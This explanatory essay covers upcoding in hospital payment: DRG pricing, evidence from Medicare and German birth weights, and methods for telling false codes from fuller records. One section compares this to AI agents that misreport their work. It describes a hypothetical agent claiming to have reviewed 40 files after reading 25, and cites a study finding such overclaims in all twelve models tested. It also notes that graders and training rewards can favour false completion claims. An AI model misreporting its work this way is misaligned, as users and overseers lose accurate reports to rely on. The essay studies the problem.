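# Upcoding in Hospital Payment and What Its Detection Teaches About AI Agents That Misreport Their Work

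## How payment by category makes a report worth money

Upcoding is reporting a higher-paid category of care than the patient's condition or the treatment supports. The word comes from medical billing, where a hospital translates each stay into codes that determine its payment. Until 1983, Medicare, the US federal insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities, paid hospitals roughly what their patients cost. It then began to pay a fixed sum for each kind of case, and upcoding became a standing concern in the United States.

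Hospital payment is one case of a wider problem. One party does the work and knows what it did, while another rewards the work but sees little of it and has to rely on the first party's account. If a better account earns more, the account is worth money apart from the work. In health care, the first party is the provider, such as a hospital or physician, and the second is the payer, which can be Medicare, Medicaid (the public program for people with low incomes) or a private insurer. People who use AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task in many steps with tools and then report on it, are in much the same position as the payer.

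### From paying costs to paying by category

Under Medicare's older rule, as the Senate Finance Committee's *Explanation of the Administration's Medicare Hospital Prospective Payment Proposal* (1983) describes it, hospitals were paid after the fact for their "reasonable costs", up to certain limits, so a hospital that did more received more. *The Government Built It, and the Private Sector Came*, an account of how public money shaped for-profit medicine, recalls that hospitals and their doctors had good reason to keep patients in bed longer, and that Milton Roemer of UCLA said in 1968 that "a bed built is a bed filled". The rule encouraged hospitals to overtreat patients, but they gained little by calling a mild pneumonia a severe one, because the diagnosis did not set the payment.

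Congress changed the rule in April 1983 with the *Social Security Amendments of 1983*. Under the new system, called prospective payment, Medicare sets a sum in advance for each category of case and pays it whatever the hospital spends. The categories are called diagnosis-related groups, or DRGs. More than 25 countries have since adopted some variant, according to the systematic review *Physicians′ and Hospital Administrators′ Perspectives of Diagnosis‐Related Groups (DRGs) in High‐Income Countries*.

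A small model is the easiest way to see how each payment rule affects the amount of care. In *Provider Behavior Under Prospective Reimbursement*, Ellis and McGuire (1986) model a physician who chooses the quantity *q* of hospital services for a patient and cares about both the patient's benefit and the hospital's profit. Each further unit of service costs the hospital *c* and gives the patient a benefit *b(q)*, which shrinks as *q* grows. The physician values a dollar of patient benefit at α dollars of hospital profit.

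When Medicare repays all costs, the hospital's profit is zero at every *q*, so the physician keeps adding services until *b(q)* = 0. This is too much care, because the last services cost money and do the patient almost no good. When Medicare pays a fixed sum, each unit of service reduces the hospital's profit by *c*, and the physician stops where α*b(q)* = *c*. If α is 1, this is the efficient point, where the last service is worth exactly what it costs. Ellis and McGuire thought α was more likely below 1, because doctors depend on hospitals for beds and equipment. In that case, the physician provides too little care.

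Their remedy was to combine a smaller fixed sum with a fraction *r* of actual costs. The hospital then bears only (1 − *r*)*c* for each service, the physician stops where α*b(q)* = (1 − *r*)*c*, and setting *r* = 1 − α restores the efficient amount. Because less of the payment depends on the category, a hospital also gains less by reporting a higher-paying one.

Ellis and McGuire did not count moving a patient to a better-paid category on paper as a large social cost. If the hospital does nothing else, Medicare loses what the hospital gains and no resources are wasted. Waste begins when the hospital admits someone, or operates, in order to reach the category. This is fair as welfare accounting, but it doesn't help a payer that wants to know what its money bought.

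### From the patient's chart to the payment

The hospital produces nearly all of the paperwork that determines a patient's DRG. *How Do Hospitals Respond to Payment Incentives?* (Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin, 2016) describes the steps. Doctors and nurses record diagnoses, test results and treatments in the patient's chart, and a physician summarizes the stay after discharge. Coding staff, who work for the hospital or for a firm it hires, then translate the summary into standard diagnosis and procedure codes. They are supposed to drop any code that the chart does not support. The claim can list one principal diagnosis (the main problem that required inpatient care), up to 24 secondary diagnoses and up to 25 procedures.

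A computer program called the GROUPER assigns the claim to a diagnosis-related group (DRG). The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, describes the program's logic in *Defining the Medicare Severity Diagnosis Related Groups (MS-DRGs), Version 43.1* (2026). The program works from what the hospital reports, so it can detect an invalid code but not a valid code for a disease the patient never had.

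The principal diagnosis, or the operation if there was one, places the stay in a base DRG such as pneumonia or heart failure. The secondary diagnoses then decide how severe the case counts as being. CMS ranks every diagnosis code by how much it tends to raise the cost of a stay when it appears as a secondary diagnosis:

- A major complication or comorbidity, such as sepsis or acute respiratory failure, puts the stay at the highest level.
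- An ordinary complication or comorbidity, such as an acute flare-up of asthma, puts it at the middle level.
- Anything else, such as common high blood pressure, leaves it at the lowest.

A comorbidity is a condition the patient already had on arrival, while a complication develops during the stay. Not every base DRG has all three levels. For fiscal year 2026, MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, counts 346 base DRGs and 772 categories once they are divided by severity (*Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System*, 2024).

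Medicare introduced this version in late 2007, partly to make the upper levels harder to reach. Before then, a chronic disease often counted as a complication. Since then, it has generally taken a new acute illness or an acute phase of the chronic one. Gowrisankaran and colleagues report that 77.7 percent of 2006 admissions had at least one complication that counted under the old criteria, while 40.3 percent of the same admissions did under the new criteria. A secondary diagnosis also doesn't count if it is too closely related to the principal one, and neither do certain harms that happen in the hospital, such as injuries from falls. However, the hospital itself reports whether the harm was present on arrival.

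In general, the most serious secondary diagnosis determines the level for the whole stay, even if the other 23 are trivial. *Trend Toward More Expensive Inpatient Hospital Stays in Medicare Emerged Before COVID-19* (2021), a report by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services, found that 54 percent of the stays billed at the highest level in fiscal year 2019 reached it through just one diagnosis.

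The last step is a multiplication, which CMS's *MS-DRG Classifications and Software* states as follows:

payment = the hospital's base rate × the weight of the DRG

A DRG's weight is the average cost of treating its cases relative to the average across all DRGs, so cases in a DRG with a weight of 1.4 cost 40 percent more than the average case. CMS resets the weights at least once a year. To set the base rate, CMS adjusts a national rate for local wages. Teaching hospitals and hospitals with many low-income patients receive additional payments. For fiscal year 2027, the hospital association IHA lists national rates of $6,848.98 for operating costs and $540.03 for capital.

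### What one diagnosis is worth

In this invented example with realistic numbers, a hospital has a base rate of $7,000, and one condition has three severity levels with weights of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.4.

| Most serious secondary diagnosis on the claim | Weight | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Neither kind of complication | 0.7 | $4,900 |
| Ordinary complication | 1.0 | $7,000 |
| Major complication | 1.4 | $9,800 |

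Suppose the patient costs the hospital $6,500 to treat. With no complication on the claim, the hospital loses $1,600. Adding one ordinary complication to the claim raises the payment by $2,100 and turns the loss into a gain of $500. Adding a major complication as well raises the payment by another $2,800. The treatment and its cost are the same in every row. The Inspector General's 2021 brief lists Medicare's actual prices for pneumonia as $4,175, $5,691 and $8,505, so the step to the top level was also worth about $2,800.

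A hospital can gain either by reporting a higher category or by leaving the report unchanged and choosing patients who cost less to treat. In the middle row, Medicare pays $7,000 for every patient, so the hospital gains $1,500 on a patient who costs $5,500 and loses $1,500 on one who costs $8,500. Seeking out the less costly patients and avoiding the others is called case selection, and every claim it produces can be accurate. NBER's *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements* (2011), a summary of the economist Leemore Dafny's study of a 1988 price change, describes both incentives. Her data showed clear signs of upcoding and little change in the number of patients admitted.

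Medicare makes two exceptions to the fixed price, neither of which changes the $2,800. It pays extra for extremely costly stays, but the hospital must first absorb a loss, which MedPAC puts at $40,397 nationally for fiscal year 2026. Medicare then covers 80 percent of further costs in most cases. The $8,500 patient is far below that threshold. Medicare also pays by the day, instead of the full sum, when a hospital transfers a patient to another hospital well before the usual length of stay is up. Without that rule, a hospital could collect the full payment and leave half the care to another hospital.

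A hospital that adds the diagnosis may be telling the truth. The patient may have had sepsis, and a busy doctor may have failed to write it down the first time. The hospital gets the same $2,800 whether the addition is true or false, so a payer cannot tell which it is from the payment.

### Who checks the claims

Several bodies do look behind the codes, with different powers and different reasons to use them.

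- CMS writes the payment rules and hires contractors to review claims.
- Recovery auditors are private firms that review claims after Medicare has paid them, and keep a share of what they recover.
- The Inspector General audits samples of claims against medical records. In *Hospitals Overbilled Medicare $1 Billion by Incorrectly Assigning Severe Malnutrition Diagnosis Codes* (2020), its auditors found that hospitals had wrongly billed 173 of 200 claims carrying that one diagnosis.
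- The Justice Department sues providers that knowingly submit false claims, and can prosecute fraud.
- Private insurers check the claims they pay themselves, and like Medicare they expect the chart to support each secondary diagnosis.

In 2021, the HHS Office of Inspector General recommended that CMS target its reviews at the stays and hospitals most vulnerable to upcoding. CMS did not concur, but it acknowledged that more work was needed to determine how much of the change in billing was upcoding.

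### An AI agent's report on its own work

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to review forty files for security flaws. The agent opens twenty-five, finds some problems, and stops, stating in its final report that it has reviewed all forty. The software around the agent keeps a work record, a log of every file the agent opened and every command it ran, and this record lists only twenty-five files. A final report contains an overclaim when it claims work that the record shows the agent did not do.

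In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) used nearly this definition and found overclaims from all twelve models they tested. Their criterion does not depend on the agent's intent or on whether its findings were right. An agent that reads twenty-five files and admits that it read only those has not overclaimed, even if its review is poor.

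"Partial review" and "full review" work here like two severity levels. The agent has done the same reading in either case, and it can claim the full review by writing one sentence. The benefit to the agent is less obvious, since nobody pays it, but three things can take the place of payment.

An agent that has reviewed twenty-five of forty files can benefit in three ways from reporting that it reviewed them all. The most obvious is that a user who believes the review is complete will accept it, while one who learns that fifteen files remain will probably send the agent back. The second is a better evaluation score. Developers and outside testers grade agents on sets of tasks, and if the grader goes by the final report, the false claim can score higher than the honest one. The third is a higher training reward, a number that a developer's training process assigns to each attempt and uses to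 make well-scored behavior more frequent. This reward is the closest of the three to money in its effect because it changes what the model does on later tasks, while a user's acceptance may affect only the current one.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that rewards of this kind may explain the overclaims they saw, because finishing a long task takes more and more work while claiming to have finished it still takes little. They did not test this explanation, but they note that when OpenAI's model o3 made false claims about its actions, OpenAI blamed graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful.

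An agent could also gain by choosing easier work, as a hospital gains by finding patients who are cheaper to treat. If it can choose which files to read, it might read the 25 shortest and skip the 15 longest. The report "I reviewed 25 of 40 files" would be true but would make the review sound more thorough than it was.

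## Evidence that hospital codes follow prices

A payer can infer little from a single claim about why a hospital chose a code, but it can infer more from millions of claims. Suppose the price of a code rises for a reason unrelated to the patients, and hospitals start to use the code more often even though their patients are as sick as before. The higher price probably explains the increase, since changes in the patients cannot.

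Price changes unrelated to treatment costs are hard to find, because DRG weights normally follow those costs. If pneumonia patients become sicker, hospitals spend more on them and report more complications, and the weight for pneumonia rises too. Price and coding then rise together even if coders ignore prices. Dafny (2005), in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes*, noted that earlier studies could not separate the effect of prices on coding from the effect of sicker patients. She used a price change that came from a correction to the way Medicare grouped patients by age.

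Economists who study hospital coding use "upcoding" more loosely than auditors do. Dafny and Dranove (2006), in *Regulatory Exploitation and the Market for Corporate Control*, apply it to everything from careful documentation of a patient's other illnesses to outright manipulation of the record. Totals based on this broader meaning can include true diagnoses that hospitals had left unreported when reporting them brought no payment.

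### The 1988 price change

In 1987 Medicare had 473 DRGs, and 190 of them were in pairs that split one diagnosis into two codes. The higher-paying code covered every patient over 69 and younger patients with a complication, and the other covered younger patients without one. An analysis that year showed that this grouping made little sense, because complications raised the cost of a stay a great deal, but among patients without complications, older ones cost about as much as younger ones.

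In 1988 Medicare stopped using age to place patients in the top code, so that only a complication could put them there, and recalculated the payment weights. The top codes no longer included older people without complications, who had been the cheapest patients to treat. According to Dafny and Dranove, payments for top codes rose by an average of 11.3 percent and payments for bottom codes fell by 6.2 percent. At a typical base rate of $3,165, these changes raised the revenue from reporting a complication by about $550 per admission.

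Medicare's correction of its categories did not make any disease more severe. It also widened the payment gap between top and bottom codes more in some pairs than in others, so Dafny could compare the pairs with each other. Suppose the gap grows by $200 in one pair and $900 in another. If coders everywhere are becoming more thorough, or Medicare's patients are getting older, reported complications should rise in both pairs, but neither trend would make them rise more in the second. If they do, the money is the natural explanation.

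Dafny ran this test on a 20 percent sample of Medicare hospital stays from 1985 to 1991. The new rule had caused large price changes for 43 percent of admissions. Hospitals shifted patients toward the top codes and, according to NBER's summary of her work, shifted more where the price gap had widened more. Dafny estimated the extra payments at $330 million to $425 million a year and found that for-profit hospitals responded particularly strongly.

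She also checked whether treatment had changed. If the patients in these pairs had really become sicker, they should have stayed longer or needed more surgery and intensive care. She found little sign of this, or of hospitals admitting more people with the better-paid diagnoses. Care did become more intensive for elective diagnoses, where the patient and doctor can choose whether and when to treat. Hospitals spent the extra money on patients across all DRGs, including those whose prices had not changed.

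Dafny and Dranove measured hospitals' "room to upcode", which is how much a hospital's average DRG weight would rise if it moved every patient in a bottom code to the matching top code. Multiplied by 100, this is roughly the percentage by which its Medicare revenue would grow. On that scale, the median hospital's room to upcode jumped from 1.3 in 1987 to 6.3 in 1988, because older patients without complications had moved to the bottom codes. From 1988 to 1989 it fell to 5.7, and it fell faster among hospitals in for-profit chains, from 6.0 to 4.8.

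These were large sums for an industry with typical operating margins below 2 percent, and they attracted for-profit hospital systems. Between 1989 and 1992, about 3.3 percent of independent hospitals joined such a system, usually by hiring a for-profit firm to manage them. The probability of joining was 2.4 to 2.9 percentage points higher for the fifth of hospitals with the most room to upcode than for the fifth with the least. Dafny and Dranove found no such difference before 1988, after 1992, or among hospitals joining non-profit systems. The hospitals that joined for-profit systems then upcoded more than similar hospitals that stayed independent. One for-profit chain had tied its managers' bonuses to the rate of complications they coded.

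The 2007 switch to severity levels gave researchers another price change to study. *Do Hospitals Respond to Changing Incentive Structures*, a conference abstract on the switch, gives a preliminary estimate that hospitals recorded patients as 4 to 6 percent sicker under the new system. The abstract describes this estimate as only suggestive, because the patients within a category may really have changed. It proposes a test similar to Dafny's that uses the difference in weight between severity levels.

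*Regulated Revenues and Hospital Behavior* (Gross, Sacarny and colleagues, 2021) studies the same overhaul. A hospital's revenue after a reform depends partly on how it has changed its coding, so actual revenue is a poor measure of the price change it faced. The researchers instead calculated what the new rules would have paid for each hospital's patients from before the reform. The hospital could not have altered those claims in response to rules that did not yet exist.

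Price-change studies like these are good at ruling out a general trend as the cause, but they cannot rule out that hospitals honestly began keeping more thorough records where doing so became profitable. They also estimate the total excess without identifying which claims account for it. If a hospital reports 1,000 complications where past practice would predict 900, the surplus is 100, but all 1,000 claims look alike. A payer with only this information can cut prices for everyone, and Medicare did roughly that by reducing the annual increase in its rates. Dafny and Dranove point out that this penalizes hospitals equally, regardless of how much they upcode.

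### Pneumonia and the hospital's owner

Doctors often have trouble telling pneumonia from other respiratory infections, and in the 1990s Medicare paid about $2,000 more for the other infections. Silverman and Skinner (2001), in *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different*, took all the cases in this group of DRGs and measured the share that hospitals put in the most expensive one. Between 1989 and 1996 that share rose by

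- 10 percentage points at hospitals that stayed non-profit,
- 23 points at hospitals that stayed for-profit,
- 37 points at hospitals that converted to for-profit ownership.

A more severe strain of infection or a better laboratory test would have raised the share at all three, and may account for some of the 10 points. The Fiscal Times' *Incentives Spike Fee-for-Service Health Costs* (2012) also reports that Medicare expected some upcoding when it introduced DRGs, because hospitals had kept such poor records before. But a national trend doesn't explain why the rise was more than twice as large at for-profit hospitals.

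Differences in patients might explain part of the gap between for-profit and non-profit hospitals. For-profit chains were most active in the South and West, and Silverman and Skinner did find important regional effects. Hospitals that converted to for-profit ownership help separate the effect of ownership from that of region, because they changed owners but stayed in the same place. Their 37-point increase may still exaggerate what a new owner would do at an average hospital, since Dafny and Dranove's results suggest that for-profit managers were drawn to hospitals with unusually large amounts left to gain from upcoding. Ownership was also not the only factor, since non-profits in markets with many for-profit hospitals were almost as likely to upcode as their competitors, although Silverman and Skinner describe the evidence for this as limited.

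The trend reversed after 1996. By then the government had begun to pursue hospital chains for fraud, and one of them, Columbia/HCA, eventually settled for $1.7 billion. Silverman and Skinner report that their measure of upcoding dropped significantly in response to the lawsuits and bad publicity, and there is no obvious reason why respiratory infections would have become milder at that time.

Becker, Kessler and McClellan (2004), in *Detecting Medicare Abuse*, found a similar pattern in a sample of elderly patients hospitalized between 1994 and 1998 with at least one of six illnesses prone to billing abuse. Where states had increased their anti-fraud efforts, billing fell for certain types of patients and hospitals, and patients' health did not suffer. Neither result gives a count of false claims, because a hospital that fears investigation may also stop using a higher-paying code that it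 could have defended.

### The same people in two kinds of plan

Dafny compared prices before and after a rule change. Researchers can also compare two payment rules that operate at the same time. Many people on Medicare get their coverage from a private insurer instead of directly from the government. Medicare pays the insurer a sum for each member that rises with the member's risk score, a number calculated from diagnoses. In traditional Medicare, diagnoses determine what hospitals receive for inpatient stays but do not affect most payments to providers. Private insurers therefore have much more reason than most providers in traditional Medicare to make sure every diagnosis is recorded.

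Geruso and Layton (2015), in *Upcoding*, estimated that members of private plans have risk scores 6 to 16 percent higher than the same people would have in traditional Medicare. Comparing the two groups' scores directly could not have established this, because people who choose private plans may be healthier or sicker than those who don't.

The way around this is to look at everyone in a local market at once. Moving people from one kind of plan to another does not change how sick the population is. Suppose traditional Medicare would give the population an average score of 1, private plans report scores higher by a fraction *k*, and they cover a share *s* of people. The average recorded score is then

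average score = 1 + *sk*

If the private share grows from 20 to 30 percent and the average score rises by 1 percent, *k* must be about 10 percent. This estimate doesn't depend on which people switched. It would fail if the population became sicker while private plans were growing, so a careful study has to check for that.

Geruso and Layton also found that coding was more intense where insurers and providers were more closely integrated. The insurer receives the money for a higher score, but doctors record the diagnoses, and an independent doctor has little reason to spend extra time on this. This suggests that codes respond most to prices when the person recording them shares in the gain. The 6 to 16 percent difference in coding intensity could come from diagnoses that private plans invent, diagnoses that traditional Medicare misses, or both.

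### German birth weights

Changes in recorded birth weights are easier to interpret than changes in diagnoses, because weight is read from a scale while a diagnosis often involves judgment. Until 2003, German hospitals received a daily rate for newborn care. Since then, their payment has depended partly on birth weight, with eight thresholds at which a slightly lighter baby brings in more money. In an example from *What explains DRG upcoding in neonatology* (Jürges and Köberlein, 2015), a hospital receives about €13,500 more for a baby weighing 1,490 grams than for one weighing 1,510 grams, though their care should cost nearly the same.

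True birth weights have no reason to bunch on one side of 1,500 grams. In a narrow band around the threshold, about as many babies should fall just below it as just above. Suppose *N* babies truly belong on each side, and staff record a fraction *u* of the heavier group as lighter. There are then *N*(1 + *u*) recorded weights below the line out of 2*N* in total. If *R* is the share below the line, *R* = (1 + *u*)/2, and so

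*u* = 2*R* − 1

In 2008 German hospitals recorded 742 babies between 1,480 and 1,499 grams and 65 between 1,500 and 1,519 grams. That makes *R* 92 percent and *u* 84 percent. The formula is rough, partly because staff seem to have lowered the recorded weights of some babies from further above the threshold. For their main estimate, Jürges and Köberlein fitted a smooth curve to the distribution of weights and counted the surplus of babies in the 30 grams below each threshold. Between 2003 and 2010 the surplus totaled 12,133 babies and about €114 million in extra payments. The yearly surplus rose from 562 babies to 2,012.

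Hospitals were also switching to digital scales and rounding less in these years, so Jürges and Köberlein had to rule out better measurement as the cause of the pattern. They looked at 700, 1,100, 1,300 and 1,700 grams, round numbers that don't affect payment. About 40 percent of the babies near each of these weights fell just below it, both before and after 2003. The share is under half because a weight rounded to exactly 1,700 grams, for example, counts as above the line. They also looked at stillborn babies, who need no neonatal care and bring no payment for it, and found that the new payment system had no visible effect on their recorded weights. If scales or rounding habits were responsible, both groups should have shown the change.

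The comparison is imperfect because slightly too many babies were already recorded just under 1,000 and 1,500 grams before 2003. Jürges and Köberlein suggest that, apart from payment, hospitals may have wanted to improve their quality statistics, which grouped babies by weight.

To show how closely the false weights followed payment, the table compares the payment gap at each threshold with the estimated number of upcoded babies from 2003 to 2010. The gaps are for surviving babies in 2010 and are calculated from average payments on either side of each threshold.

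| Threshold | Payment gap | Upcoded babies |
|---|---|---|
| 600 g | €463 | 250 |
| 750 g | €16,080 | 665 |
| 875 g | €17,555 | 114 |
| 1,000 g | €11,910 | 1,941 |
| 1,250 g | €6,870 | 1,160 |
| 1,500 g | €13,357 | 3,908 |
| 2,000 g | €9,768 | 3,051 |
| 2,500 g | €2,972 | 1,044 |

Far more babies are born near 2,500 grams than near 600, so the counts can't be read as rates. Jürges and Köberlein found that, among the five highest thresholds, the share of upcoded babies was about 5 to 6 percentage points higher for each additional €1,000 in the payment gap. When they followed each threshold over time, the effect shrank to between 1 and 2 points and was only marginally significant. There was almost no upcoding at 875 grams, where the gap was largest. They suspect that staff didn't remember that number as well as 1,000 or 1,500. Staff clearly responded to the existence of a payoff, but the evidence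 that they responded to its exact size is weaker.

Hospitals were also selective about which babies they recorded as lighter. Upcoding was less common for babies who were unlikely to survive, which makes financial sense because a hospital received about €3,000 for a baby who died within the first few days, whatever the recorded weight. Upcoding was more common for babies born especially early for their weight, who need longer and costlier care. A hospital interested only in money would have ignored the cost of that care, since it had to pay it whatever weight it recorded. Jürges and Köberlein think that doctors and midwives found a false weight easier to justify when the payment would otherwise have fallen short of the cost.

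The false entries do not seem to have affected treatment. Reif, Wichert and Wuppermann studied all German hospital births from 2005 to 2011 and found that babies recorded below a payment threshold did not receive a different amount or quality of care.

Better documentation cannot explain why recorded birth weights cluster just below the thresholds under which hospitals are paid more. Of all the study designs, this one gives the strongest evidence that many reports were false, but an auditor could do almost nothing with it. The smooth curve implies that 569 babies were upcoded around 1,500 grams in 2008, but it does not identify which ones. Weighing a baby again would not expose a 20-gram error, because newborns lose about 10 percent of their weight in their first days.

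### The growth in severe cases since 2011

Prices do not always change when it would help a study, and most categories have no sharp threshold, but researchers can still estimate how earlier coders would have classified today's patients. Crespin, Dworsky and colleagues did this in *Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges* (December 2024), using 37.9 million hospital stays in Florida, Kentucky, New York, Washington State and Wisconsin that covered all payers, not just Medicare.

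The researchers began with hospital stays from 2011. For each of 239 base DRGs, they modeled the probability that a hospital would code a stay at the highest severity level, using the patient's age, sex, race and ethnicity, insurance, health before admission and length of stay, and allowing for lasting differences between hospitals. They then applied the models to patients from later years to predict how many would have been coded at the highest level if hospitals had kept coding as they did in 2011. Because a new set of diagnosis codes interrupted the series, they fitted the models again on 2016 data and assumed that upcoding had not changed between 2015 and 2016.

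Top-severity stays rose from 17.2 per 1,000 residents in 2011 to 24.2 in 2019, an increase of 41 percent. The model predicted a rise to 19.4, or 13 percent, so about two-thirds of the growth, 4.8 stays per 1,000, was beyond the prediction. Meanwhile, the average stay remained at about 4.9 days.

To estimate what the difference cost, Crespin and colleagues assumed that each extra top-severity stay would otherwise have been coded one level lower. On that assumption, upcoding raised payment weights in 2019 by 1.7 percent. Applied to national spending, that increase comes to $14.6 billion, including $5.8 billion from private insurers, $4.6 billion from Medicare and $1.8 billion from Medicaid. The national total depends on extrapolating from five states, which varied a lot. Upcoding had grown by 3.6 percent of stays in New York and by 14.5 percent in Washington State.

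The estimate covers only the growth since 2011. Crespin and colleagues cite work by Amanda Cook and Susan Averett, who linked the 2007 reform to a 3 percent rise in payment weights. If that figure captures all the upcoding that existed by 2011, the total for 2019 would be $40.6 billion, or 1.1 percent of all US health care payments. Medicare's share would be $11.6 billion, close to the $11 billion that MedPAC attributes to private Medicare plans' coding of risk scores that year.

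Crespin and colleagues call their two-thirds estimate an upper bound because the model can adjust only for what is in the discharge data. If patients in 2019 arrived with worse test results than patients of the same age and recorded health in 2011, the difference would appear only in their charts, and the model would count their higher severity as upcoding. Crespin and colleagues also define upcoding to include accurate coding that hospitals had previously neglected.

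The method could instead underestimate upcoding, because it measures patients' health before admission using diagnoses that hospitals record. That measure worsened by 14 percent between 2011 and 2015 and by another 19 percent between 2016 and 2019. If part of the change came from more thorough coding, the model treated it as worse health and predicted too many severe stays. The 13 percent would then include some upcoding. The measure has little overlap with the complications that set the severity level, which reduces this error but does not eliminate it.

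This design is also weaker evidence than Dafny's that codes follow prices, because it has no price change. Upcoding grew by 5.5 percent of privately insured stays and 7.6 percent of Medicare stays, and the two increases were statistically indistinguishable when measured in payment weights. Private insurers paid hospitals roughly 2.4 times Medicare's prices in 2019, so if higher prices drove upcoding, one might expect it to have grown most among privately insured patients.

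Heart failure had the largest increase. By 2019, hospitals coded an extra 27 percent of these stays at the top level compared with 2011. Much of the change involved codes for the specific type of heart failure. One of them, for a sudden worsening of chronic diastolic heart failure, appeared on 2.7 percent of heart failure stays in 2016 and 20.6 percent in 2019. Federal guidelines issued for 2017 explained how to use these codes, so some hospitals may have been following them. Crespin and colleagues had no clinical records, so they could not determine which stays were upcoded.

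## Telling a false code from a fuller record

A new diagnosis can appear on a claim for very different reasons, and only some of them involve a false report.

### Four reasons for one extra diagnosis

Take a 78-year-old Medicare patient with pneumonia, at a hospital that receives $4,900 for her stay without a complication and $7,000 with an ordinary one. Low blood sodium counts as an ordinary complication, and the hospital lists it on her claim. A normal level is roughly 135 to 145 millimoles per liter. Any of the following could have happened:

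- The diagnosis is false. Her sodium stayed at about 140 throughout.
- The diagnosis is true but changed nothing in her care. One test came back at 133, nobody responded, and the next routine test was normal.
- The diagnosis is true, and the hospital used to leave such diagnoses out. Her sodium fell to 124, so the doctor restricted her fluids and repeated the test. In earlier years the doctor would have written down only the number, which a coder may not turn into a diagnosis. Now the doctor also writes the name of the condition.
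- The diagnosis is an honest error. The coder mistook a note about last year's stay for a note about this one.

National coding guidelines allow a secondary diagnosis on the claim only if it affected the stay, for example because someone had to evaluate, treat or monitor it. So the reading of 133 doesn't belong on the claim, even though it was real. But the rule is easy to satisfy. If the doctor had ordered one extra blood test because of that reading, the hospital could argue that it had evaluated the condition.

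The narrow definition of upcoding covers only unsupported codes, while the wide definition that many economists use also covers accurate ones. Gowrisankaran and colleagues use a definition close to the narrow one in an earlier version of their study, where "bill inflation" is any coding that a sufficiently thorough audit would reverse.

| What happened | Narrow definition | Wide definition | Fraud |
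|---|---|---|---|
| False diagnosis | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the hospital knew |
| True, but no effect on care | Yes, if the auditor applies the rule strictly | Yes | Only if the hospital knowingly broke the rule |
| True, formerly left out | No | Yes | No |
| Honest error | Yes | Only if such errors become more common | No |

The last column depends on the hospital's state of mind. The False Claims Act, the main US law against false bills to the government, covers a hospital that knows its claim is false, deliberately avoids finding out, or recklessly disregards the truth. A hospital that discovers an honest error must repay any overpayment and can be liable under the same law if it knowingly keeps the money.

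Some cases are easy to classify once someone describes what happened. Gowrisankaran and colleagues recount Dafny's interview with a medical resident whose hospital's coding staff asked her to replace "urinary tract infection" with "septicemia", a far more serious diagnosis, because the hospital was "underpaid". A payer rarely hears such conversations, but it might check whether a hospital's errors tend to be in its own favor, since careless errors should lower payments about as often as they raise them. This test can mislead, because a hospital that rechecks only its low-paying claims will be left with errors in its own favor even if nobody lied.

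### Coding the same charts again

In a re-coding study, independent coders with no stake in the payment code a sample of the hospital's charts again. Comparing their codes with the hospital's gives an error rate for one year. Doing this for charts from two different years shows how much of a rise in reported severity came from the hospital's coding.

In an invented example, the average DRG weight on hospitals' claims rises from 1.20 to 1.26 from one year to the next, while the average weight independent coders assign to the same stays rises from 1.18 to 1.22. The charts support a rise of 0.04, and the other 0.02 comes from changes in the hospitals' coding. This comparison works even if the independent coders are stricter than the hospitals' coders, as long as they are equally strict in both years.

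In *How Much Change in the Case Mix Index Is DRG Creep?*, Carter, Newhouse and Relles (1990) applied this method to Medicare stays from 1986 and 1987. "Creep" is an old name for the drift toward higher-paying codes. They estimated that about two-thirds of the rise in average weight between the two years was real and the rest came from coding. After their follow-up study of 1987 and 1988, Medicare assumed for many years that real severity grew by 1.0 to 1.4 percent a year, and attributed any further growth in average weight to coding.

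Re-coding is good at catching a coder who goes beyond the chart, but it is much weaker once the chart itself has changed, because the independent coders see only the chart and not the patient. If doctors start writing "hyponatremia" where they used to write a sodium level of "124", the independent coders will find more complications too, and the increase will look real in the study. They can also miss a false diagnosis that a doctor has written into the chart.

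### Electronic records and the cost of honest coding

Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin examined what it costs a hospital to report a true diagnosis. Someone has to find the evidence, record it in the required form and include it in the discharge summary. If that work costs more than the diagnosis adds to the hospital's payment, an honest hospital will leave the diagnosis out. Lowering the cost will therefore raise reported severity, even if nobody lies.

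The study covers Medicare hospital stays from 2005 to 2009. The 2007 reform made complications rarer and harder to document. Among conditions that could be matched before and after the reform, the share of stays at the top severity level fell from 72 percent in 2006 to 28 percent in 2008.

Their first test resembles Dafny's. For each hospital and condition they estimated

share of stays at the top level = γ × (top weight − bottom weight) + the hospital's usual share for that condition + the national trend + other hospital characteristics

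A positive γ means that hospitals use the top code more when the price gap widens. Before the reform, γ was 0.63, so a 0.4 increase in the gap was associated with a rise of a quarter of a percentage point in the share of stays given the top code. This effect was small but statistically clear, and for-profit hospitals did not respond more strongly than non-profits. After the reform, γ was −2.9, with a standard error of 1.55.

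Gowrisankaran and colleagues read the change as a sign that documentation costs had become more important than revenue. This is plausible, but the result also fits poorly with their own theory. A higher price should encourage a hospital to document true complications too, so γ should be positive whether hospitals are dishonest or merely busy. A negative estimate from just over two years of data may mean that the test was too noisy to find an effect.

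The comparison between hospitals with and without electronic medical records is more informative. These systems carry forward diagnoses from earlier visits and prompt doctors for the documentation that a diagnosis requires. The comparison covers 1,522 hospitals that had such systems before 2007 and 256 that still had none at the end of 2009. Use of the top codes fell in both groups after the reform, but it fell by 2.0 percentage points less at the hospitals with electronic records.

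The gap opened in the quarter when the reform took effect, with no trend toward it beforehand. Patients at the hospitals with electronic records did not begin traveling farther or undergoing more procedures, and their stays became slightly shorter, whereas sicker patients would have stayed longer. The gain appeared only among patients who did not have surgery, where it reached 2.67 points. Among surgical patients, top codes fell by about 1.9 points relative to the other hospitals. Surgeons use these systems less and have less reason to record secondary illnesses, so the pattern fits the idea that the software saved documentation work.

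The comparison doesn't show whether the extra codes were true. The same software lets a doctor copy a diagnosis from one note to the next, which also makes an outdated or false diagnosis easier to report. The two groups of hospitals differed in other ways too, averaging 264 beds in one group and 111 in the other.

For this reason, the most important test concerns diagnoses that a hospital would rather not report. In October 2008 Medicare stopped paying extra for certain preventable complications, such as a urinary infection from a catheter, if the patient acquired them in the hospital. Hospitals report whether this happened in a field on the claim. If hospitals with electronic records had been using those records mainly to inflate bills, we would expect them to have reported fewer of these complications as acquired in the hospital.

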